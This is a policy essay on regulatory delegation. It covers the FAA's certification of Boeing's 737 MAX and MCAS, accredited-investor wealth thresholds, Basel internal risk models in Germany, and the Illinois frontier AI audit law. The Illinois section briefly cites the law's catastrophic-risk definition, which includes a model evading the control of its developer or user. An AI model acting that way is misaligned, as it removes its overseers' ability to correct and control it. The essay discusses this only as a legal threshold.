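The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long given aircraft manufacturers part of what the FDA refused Harrison.ai. It does not excuse new aircraft from certification, but it lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the certifying. This is delegation: the law still requires the check and the regulator still answers for the result, while the regulated company carries out part of the work. (Bank supervisors do something similar when they approve banks' internal risk models.)

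The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators have studied the 737 MAX in unusual detail.

### Who qualifies and who does the checking

The current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. Federal rules require an applicant to have what the FAA considers sufficient facilities, resources and staff for the functions it wants to take on, as well as sufficient experience with FAA requirements and procedures and with the work itself. These requirements are proxies for competence, although they are closer to the task than Harrison.ai's single past clearance. The rule on qualifications does not require evidence of how often the applicant's earlier findings turned out to be right.

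*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how the system worked in practice and draws on some 600,000 pages of records. A company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) forms a unit of its own employees, known at the time as authorised representatives, who make findings on the FAA's behalf while the company pays and supervises them.

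The FAA sets the standards, chooses which tasks to delegate, oversees the unit and approves the overall design. It meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and keep safety-critical and novel ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. A lot of certification work is routine, so the high share alone doesn't show that the FAA delegated too much. Which tasks it delegated, and how it decided they were safe to delegate, matter more.

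### How MCAS grew

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher than those of earlier 737s, so at steep angles engine thrust could push the nose up further and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

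At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly. According to the House committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after this change or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed.

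Aviation engineers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe failures must be rarer. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The rating relied on pilots correcting the problem quickly. Boeing's documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but they also recorded a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

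The rating was very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight-hours (an invented figure). To keep the resulting crashes within the standard of one in a billion flight-hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could react too slowly. Boeing already knew that one professional test pilot had reacted slowly.

On 28 October 2018 a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight,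 which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most of the Ethiopian captain's hours were on earlier 737s that did not have MCAS.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and sometimes described it as new, but did not convey how it worked or how powerful it had become. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Their reason, according to the minutes, was that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

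On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

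The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with each other. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood the software, they would probably have asked for a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

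The FAA wanted to review novel and safety-critical items itself, but it relied largely on Boeing's descriptions to identify them. Under this kind of delegation, a manufacturer can influence how much of its work the regulator checks by describing a new function as a small addition to an old one.

### Skill, incentives or supervision

The failure has three plausible explanations: Boeing's engineers weren't good enough, commercial incentives distorted competent work, or the FAA lacked the information and staff to supervise. A company's experience and resources are mainly evidence of skill, so they are more relevant to the first explanation than to the other two.

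Some of Boeing's failures look like incompetence. When the MAX's chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. In June 2016 an employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing also tested the software for a cockpit alert that warns when the plane's two sensors disagree, but missed a fault that disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet.

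But Boeing employees had noticed most of the fatal weaknesses in MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect it, and in 2016 others raised the issue of repeated activations. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
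| Stabiliser movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time |
| How pilots stop it | Pull back on the controls | Carry out a procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

The company therefore had most of the relevant knowledge but failed to get it to the people making the decisions. I would still call that a failure of competence, but by the organisation rather than its engineers. Years in business or the number of engineers would not reveal it.

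The evidence that incentives mattered is strong. Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a proposed back-up speed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

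Incentives explain Boeing's choices about disclosure and training better than they explain its engineering decisions. Boeing strengthened MCAS to meet a certification requirement on stalls, and the engineer who concluded that the repeated activations were not a safety issue may simply have been wrong. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing withheld information about MCAS from pilots deliberately or through poor judgement.

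The finding on pressure does not depend on the House report, which Democratic staff wrote. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called that report partisan. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes the international panel's finding of "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the aircraft after the crashes.

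The FAA was also poorly equipped to supervise Boeing. Its Boeing office had 24 engineers, six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 authorised representatives. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

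More staff and information might not have been enough. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. After the Lion Air crash, the agency knew much more about MCAS, but its emergency directive to airlines did not mention the software. The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

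All three explanations have some support, but a general lack of engineering skill has the least. Boeing's incentives affected what it told the FAA, and the FAA's shortage of staff made gaps in that information harder to notice. Boeing had been making 737s for half a century and would have passed almost any test of experience or resources, but such a test would not have measured whether its employees could report bad news to the regulator.

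### The case for delegation

There are serious arguments for delegation. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere use it too. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. The FAA also could not easily replace the manufacturers' experts. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that supports delegation. Even after the crashes, the international panel wanted to improve the certification system rather than replace it, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

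The staffing argument is a good reason to delegate routine work, but a much weaker one for delegating the safety analysis of a new system that can push an aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. The FAA does not need to match Boeing's workforce to examine a few such systems closely.

The safety record is less persuasive than it sounds. It reflects pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and the FAA's own checks as well as delegation, and many of the aircraft in service had designs older than ODA. It also counts only US airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign carriers. In May 2019, after both crashes, the FAA's acting head told foreign regulators that there had been one death in ten years and 90 million flights.

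Even a perfect record could not confirm the one-in-a-billion standard. If those 90 million flights lasted two hours on average, they total 180 million flight-hours. If every aircraft had carried the same system and it had never failed catastrophically, the data would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 17 in a billion per hour, at the usual 95% confidence level. Regulators have to examine the design because flight experience accumulates too slowly to show that the system is safe enough.

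### The 2020 law and the door-plug accident

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals in a manufacturer's ODA unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. These provisions address the MCAS failures by giving the FAA more information and making it safer for the unit's members to contradict their supervisors, rather than by requiring the manufacturer to have more experience.

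The next major failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). The agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations (Fortune, 2025), about what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

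The accident suggests that taking work back from a manufacturer is not enough. Every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. FAA inspectors were therefore signing the certificates for new MAX aircraft when this one left the factory. The missing parts were behind a finished cabin wall, where an external check at the end of the production line was unlikely to find them.

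### Testing Boeing before returning its authority

The FAA first tried to return Boeing's authority over certificates in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later found that the agency had no objective criteria for doing so, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. Even if one aircraft in ten had a serious defect, three inspections would find no such defect 73% of the time.

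The second attempt was much better. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks, so their inspectors could be compared at the same factories over the same period (FAA, 2025). FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

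The result is encouraging, but the agency's announcement gives no defect counts, so outsiders can't judge how close the findings were or how large a difference the trial could have detected. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. Similar findings could also mean that both groups miss the same defects. The FAA could have measured how many defects each group missed by adding known defects or by taking apart a random sample of aircraft after inspection.

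The FAA still inspects and audits Boeing's production, and says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they might be more likely to notice missing bolts. It also renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years in May 2025. The trial provides little evidence about that wider authority, which also covers design work. A final inspection can establish that an aircraft matches its approved design, but it would not detect problems in the design itself, such as those with MCAS.

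## Finance: accredited investors and banks' own risk models

The FAA expects a manufacturer to have suitable staff, facilities and experience before delegating work to it. Some financial rules rely more explicitly on resources. In the United States, people with enough income or wealth may buy securities that come without the usual disclosures. Under the international Basel rules, a bank with the money and expertise to build its own risk models may use them to calculate how large a safety buffer it needs, once its supervisor has approved them. Researchers have collected data on both groups that can be used to check how well resources indicate competence. The rules also differ in who loses when an investor or bank has the resources but lacks the competence.

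### Who counts as an accredited investor

A company that offers securities to the American public normally has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose detailed information about itself. It can avoid this by selling privately, mostly to "accredited investors". Individuals qualify if their net worth exceeds $1 million, not counting their main home, or if they earned more than $200,000 (or $300,000 as a couple) in each of the past two years and expect to do so again. The SEC's *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) estimates that offerings exempt from registration raised about $2.7 trillion in 2019, more than twice as much as registered ones.

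The idea of an accredited investor comes from a 1953 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Ralston Purina*. The court held that an exemption for private sales should depend on whether the buyers need the law's protection or can "fend for themselves". In 1982 the SEC turned this test into dollar thresholds. It acknowledged in 2020 that the rule had used wealth as "a proxy for financial sophistication". It has also long justified the exemption on the ground that wealthy people can bear a loss.

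The accredited investor rule excuses the seller from disclosure on the assumption that the buyer can ask the right questions or survive the consequences of not asking them. The exemption doesn't depend on any assumption that the seller is able or honest.

### Knowledge and the capacity to lose money

Wealthier people know more about investing, but the relationship is modest. *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 6,392 Americans to compare accredited investors with investors who did not qualify. On an 11-question test about mutual funds, accredited investors averaged 5.9 correct answers and the others 3.7. On three questions about probability, the averages were 1.6 and 1.4.

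The mutual-fund scores imply a correlation of about 0.3 between accreditation and knowledge. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accredited investor would outscore a randomly chosen non-accredited one about 70% of the time. These figures slightly overstate how well wealth predicts knowledge, because some of the accredited group qualified through a professional licence. The average accredited investor missed almost half the questions, and mutual funds are simpler than most private offerings.

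In the survey, 16.6% of accredited investors said someone had convinced them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return, compared with 10.1% of other investors. Such promises are a common feature of fraud. The difference doesn't show that accredited investors are more gullible, because wealthy people presumably receive more such offers and some respondents may have been thinking of a safe bank deposit. The survey also didn't measure whether accredited investors make better investments. But the result gives little support to the idea that they can do without protection.

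Wealth is better evidence that someone can absorb a loss than that they understand an investment. The CFA Institute's *Striking the Right Balance* (2020), from a professional body for investment analysts, considers the thresholds a reasonable proxy for the ability to absorb losses as long as they keep up with inflation, but says they don't account for knowledge and experience. A surgeon with $5 million who has never read a balance sheet can lose $50,000 on a start-up without much hardship. In a speech quoted in Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked why the rule should exclude a finance professor earning $100,000 while presuming that people who inherit wealth are better qualified. His example is persuasive about knowledge, but the professor may still be unable to afford the loss.

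Whether someone can afford a loss also depends on how much they invest, which the rule does not limit. A person with $1.1 million in savings may put all of it into one company. If the ability to bear losses were the main justification, a cap on the share of wealth invested would make more sense than a threshold alone. The SEC discussed investment limits as an alternative in 2020 but did not adopt them.

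Sellers can use the size of a purchase as evidence of wealth. Under SEC staff guidance described by the law firm Troutman, a seller may verify that a buyer is accredited by setting a high minimum investment and obtaining written assurances. This will usually work, but a buyer who invests more than they can afford will look wealthier the more they put at risk.

### What inflation did to the thresholds

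The dollar thresholds for accredited investors have barely changed since the early 1980s. SEC staff estimated that 1.8% of US households qualified in 1983 and 18.5% in 2022, and attributed the growth largely to inflation, according to a law firm's blog (Cooley PubCo, 2023). If the SEC had indexed the thresholds to inflation, about 6.5% of households would have qualified in 2022. The net-worth threshold would have risen to about $3 million and an income threshold to $607,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor*. The staff expected about 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if the thresholds were not adjusted.

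The SEC therefore ended up exempting sales to ten times as large a share of households without ever deciding that so many more people could look after themselves. It tightened the rule once, in 2011, by excluding the value of a main home. Any fixed threshold can drift like this. Several state AI laws set one at 10^26 operations, though there the drift would bring more companies under review as computing gets cheaper.

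The money behind the thresholds has changed too. Many Americans once had pensions that their employers managed, whereas now they hold retirement accounts that they manage themselves and that count towards the $1 million. A 65-year-old with exactly that sum has $40,000 a year for 25 years, before any growth, and can't easily lose much of it. Carman and colleagues found that leaving retirement accounts out of the net-worth test would cut the share of individuals who qualify from 12.6% to 9.4%. (Their figures are lower than the staff review's partly because they counted people instead of households.)

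According to Cooley PubCo, SEC staff also admitted in their review of the rule, then 41 years old, that the agency had too little information about accredited investors' sophistication to judge how well the thresholds measured it.

### Credentials and a proposed exam

Since 2020 people have also been able to qualify as accredited investors, whatever their wealth, by holding one of three professional securities licences. On 30 September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on adding more credentials, including those of certified public accountants, certified financial planners and chartered financial analysts, along with an exam open to any adult.

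The National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor* describes the exam as about 75 multiple-choice questions over two hours, covering subjects such as investment risks, financial statements and conflicts of interest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would write the exam, and a pass would be valid for ten years. The comment period ended on 4 December 2026. Congress may separately require such an exam. The House passed a bill to do so in 2025, and Taft's *U.S. House Of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition Of "Accredited Investor"* (2026) reports that the House has since passed the INVEST Act, which includes the same idea.

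An exam is clearly a better measure of knowledge than wealth, because it tests knowledge directly, but much depends on how hard it is. FINRA would base it on an existing entry-level securities industry exam. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, opposes using that exam for this purpose and wants a test of relevant knowledge combined with practical experience. Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026) says candidates could retake the new exam 30 days after a failure, or 180 days after three failures in two years. Someone with a 30% chance of passing each time would pass within three attempts about two times in three, if the attempts are independent.

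The exam would also create the opposite problem to the wealth test, because a graduate with $20,000 in savings could pass it and lose everything on one private offering. The SEC says it has no evidence that the 2020 credentials have harmed investors. That is mildly reassuring, but the agency had little information about accredited investors.

Still, these weaknesses may be tolerable because investors mostly risk their own money. The 2026 notices would let credential holders qualify only when buying for their own accounts, not on someone else's behalf. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2020) objects to the whole concept of accredited investors because she thinks a regulator should respect people's freedom to bear the consequences of their own decisions. If she is right, there is little need for a proxy for competence, since people should be free to risk their own money whether or not they invest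 well.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital requirement

A bank's capital is its funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), governments regulate capital because deposit insurance, central bank support and the expectation of a bailout protect banks from some of the consequences of failure, which gives them an incentive to take more risk than is good for society. Capital requirements make shareholders bear more of the loss.

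The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from major economies, sets the international standards for bank capital. Its 1988 rules put loans into a few broad categories and required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Ordinary company loans had a risk weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was strong or close to bankruptcy. The second version of the rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default within a year, which a formula converted into a risk weight.

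The table below applies the Basel II formula to a hypothetical €100 million company loan, using the standard assumptions that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and that the loan has two and a half years to run.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 122% | €9.8 million |
| 2.0% | 115% | €9.2 million |
| 1.0% | 92% | €7.4 million |
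| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 0.1% | 30% | €2.4 million |

If the true probability of default is 1% and the bank reports 0.5%, it needs a quarter less capital. The €7.4 million that should have supported this loan could then support €133 million of similar lending. Understating the probability reduces required capital most for safe borrowers. Lowering the estimate by half a percentage point saves €1.8 million if the estimate starts at 1%, but only €0.6 million if it starts at 2.5%.

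Supervisors required evidence for a bank's estimates. A German bank had to submit a plan for moving its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, and show that it had used each model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. It then had to validate the model every year and correct it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. This test is much more demanding than an income threshold, but it is also expensive, and only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which both the bank and the supervisor had to monitor.

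### What happened in Germany

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans to compare the banks' estimates with what borrowers later did. Because approval was granted one portfolio at a time, they could also compare loans within the same bank. Between 2008 and 2012, a bank's estimates affected the capital requirement for some of its loans, while the estimates it reported for loans still awaiting approval had no effect on capital.

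The banks' estimates of default rates were too low in every year for the loans where they determined required capital. They averaged 1.8%, while actual default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans still awaiting approval for model-based capital requirements, the estimates averaged 2.6% and actual rates ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. So the banks rated the riskier group of loans as safer. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

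To account for possible differences between the two groups of borrowers that the banks' models missed, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, one whose estimate counted towards its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not yet. Both banks were predicting the same event, since a default on one loan generally triggers a default on the others. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower. At the typical borrower's level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

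The pattern also fits the banks' incentives. The underestimation was worst for low-risk companies, where a lower risk estimate reduces required capital the most, and banks with less spare capital reported lower estimates. It was greater under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. It seemed to be smaller for the 0.1% of companies that had an outside credit rating, possibly because a supervisor could compare the rating with the bank's estimate.

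Banks also charged more interest on the model-based loans, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that their lending staff recognised risks that the reported estimates left out. These rates are less certain than the other figures because Behn and colleagues had to infer them from company accounts for a subset of the loans.

This could all happen without fraud, and Behn and colleagues do not allege any. They found that the problem was concentrated in new lending, and that banks did not lower the estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. In 2010, the estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible explanation is that staff had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower once doing so would require the bank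 to hold more capital. A model can also become less accurate if a bank lends more to companies whose risk the model underestimates.

Supervisors had approved the models on evidence from years when the estimates did not affect the bank's capital requirement. Three years of honest internal use showed that a model could work, but not that it would keep working once the bank gained from low estimates. This may be the study's most important lesson for other competence tests, since a company's past record usually comes from before it had the exemption.

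Supervisors approved the better models first. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not, yet produced more biased estimates. The study covers one country, five years and only loans of at least €1.5 million, but Behn and colleagues cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings.

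The change was meant to reward more sophisticated risk measurement, but it also gave an advantage over small banks to large ones, whose failure would do the most damage. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that kept the standard approach.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The German study needed several years of defaults, but supervisors can check banks' models more quickly by asking many banks to assess the same borrowers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) did this with 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions. It gave them a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies, and asked them to estimate each borrower's probability of default. Banks that modelled it also estimated the share of the loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted. Banks answered only for borrowers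 they had lent to, so the answers should reflect the estimates they used in practice.

The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier, but not about how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Some banks assigned lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region.

To estimate how much these differences could matter, the Basel Committee assumed that every bank reported capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then replaced each bank's risk weights with the group median. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8% and another's rose to 11.8%, but 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%. In an earlier exercise, 15 banks modelled the same trading portfolios, and the Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* found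 variation of about the same size.

Ranking borrowers well takes skill, but it isn't enough to set capital. A bank that halved all its risk estimates would rank its borrowers in the same order. The correlation between its estimates and actual outcomes wouldn't change either, because every estimate was multiplied by the same number. Anyone who uses predictive validity to decide whom to trust should therefore also check whether the predictions are too optimistic on average.

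The exercise could not show which banks were right. These borrowers seldom default, so there were few outcomes to compare with the estimates, and the median would also be wrong if most banks were overoptimistic. The Basel Committee warned that an unusual estimate is not necessarily a mistake. Some banks had deliberately adjusted their figures because they had so little data. The results were better for ordinary lending, where defaults are common. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covered loans to households and small businesses at 35 banks and found a reasonable relationship between estimated and actual defaults, on average across banks. That average can hide individual banks whose estimates are too high or too low.

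### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

Suppose the standard formulas put a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion and its own models put them at €50 billion. At 8%, the models imply €4 billion of capital, but the full floor raises this to €5.8 billion. A second bank with the same standard figure, whose models give €80 billion, is unaffected. The floor limits the damage from an optimistic model without requiring the supervisor to find the error among thousands of parameters. It does not correct a model whose result is too low but still above the floor, as would be the case if the second bank's true figure were €90 billion.

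European Union law phases in the floor slowly, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and the full 72.5% from 2030. At the 2026 level, the first bank needs only €4.4 billion. The United Kingdom is scheduled to start its own phase-in in January 2027.

Banks object that the standard formulas are crude and can misprice risk. The earlier table illustrates the problem, since a flat charge of €8 million is more than three times what the formula gives for the safest loan and too little for the riskiest. Because riskier borrowers pay higher interest, a bank under a flat charge has a reason to sell its safe loans and keep the risky ones. This criticism of the 1988 rules is one reason the Basel Committee allowed banks to use their own models. A floor brings back some of that incentive to sell for a bank whose loans really are safe. The Basel Committee's 2013 report also partly supports the banks, since it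 attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights to real differences in what they held.

The banks are right that their models contain useful information about which loans are riskier, but that doesn't mean the models should also determine the overall level of capital. Where defaults are common, a supervisor could keep a bank's ranking of its loans and scale the estimates to match actual defaults. Governments and very large companies default too rarely for this, so a crude floor is easier to defend.

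### Whose losses they are

An accredited investor who overestimates their own judgement bears most of the loss. Their family or creditors may suffer too, but the law can reasonably give adults a lot of freedom to take such risks, even if wealth is a mediocre guide to knowledge. When a bank underestimates its risks, its shareholders keep the profits in good years, but deposit insurers, taxpayers and the wider economy share the losses in bad ones. The bank therefore should not decide alone whether to accept those risks, however good its models are.

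An AI developer is usually in the bank's position, since other people would bear much of the harm from its mistakes. Someone who tries an experimental AI tool on their own investments after fair warning is more like the accredited investor, but a hospital that uses such a tool on its patients is not.

The developer's estimates are also harder to check than the bank's. Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates for tens of thousands of loans with defaults within a year, but a developer's estimate of a rare disaster may go untested until the disaster happens. Supervisors who distrust a bank's model can fall back on a standard formula, but regulators do not yet have one for the most severe risks from AI.

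## Frontier AI developers: who must be reviewed under current rules

None of the main American or European rules on frontier AI exempts a developer from external review because it is experienced, rich or well regarded. The American state laws place more duties on large companies than on small ones. But compulsory review is rare. Two of the three state laws require only disclosure, the main federal agreement is voluntary, and the European code for the most capable models contains two exemptions, one of which comes close to rewarding a developer's record.

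### Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

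The Act applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Developer | Basic report on each new model | Incident reports | Safety framework | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
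| Above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^26 operations, lower revenue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Below 10^26 operations, any revenue | No | No | No | No |

The safety framework is a published document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

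Accredited investors and sophisticated banks get lighter rules because of their resources, but Illinois places heavier duties on AI developers with more resources. Smaller developers get relief to limit their compliance burden.

Revenue is a crude basis for that relief. A start-up could spend $3 billion of its investors' money on training a model and still not have to be audited, because it has few customers yet. Using the previous year's revenue also delays audits. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in February 2028 would become a large developer in January 2029 and would not have to hire an auditor until April. As developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, some dangerous models could fall below the computing threshold.

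### What the Illinois auditor checks

Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes third-party audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes safety audits of frontier models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal controls. A reader of the first two might expect an outsider to test the model rather than examine the company.

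Skadden is closer to the enrolled text, the version both chambers passed. Even so, the audit covers only "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, summarise the risks of internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. Section 10 also does not require the auditor to test a model.

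The audit could still uncover serious problems. If a company promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor must find out whether it ran those tests. The auditor must also describe any material departures from the requirements, recommend improvements, and assess whether the company has given senior staff real authority over compliance.

But the developer writes the framework and sets its own danger thresholds. Suppose a company asks each new model 50 questions about pathogens and adds safeguards only if the model answers at least 45 correctly. The auditor can confirm that the company asked the questions and applied the rule, but Section 10 does not require the auditor to decide whether 50 questions are enough or whether a model that answers 44 correctly is safe. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because they violate the Act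 if they break their own frameworks.

This makes the audit more like the FDA's Pre-Cert appraisals, which could not replace product reviews. Illinois has no product review to replace, so an audit is clearly better than nothing, but a good result should offer little reassurance about a specific model.

### Who does the audit and who sees the result

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", and the Act's only example is experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This is a fairly weak proxy for competence, since a firm could gain that experience by hiring a few specialists. Section 10 does not require the auditor to be licensed or the state to approve the developer's choice of auditor.

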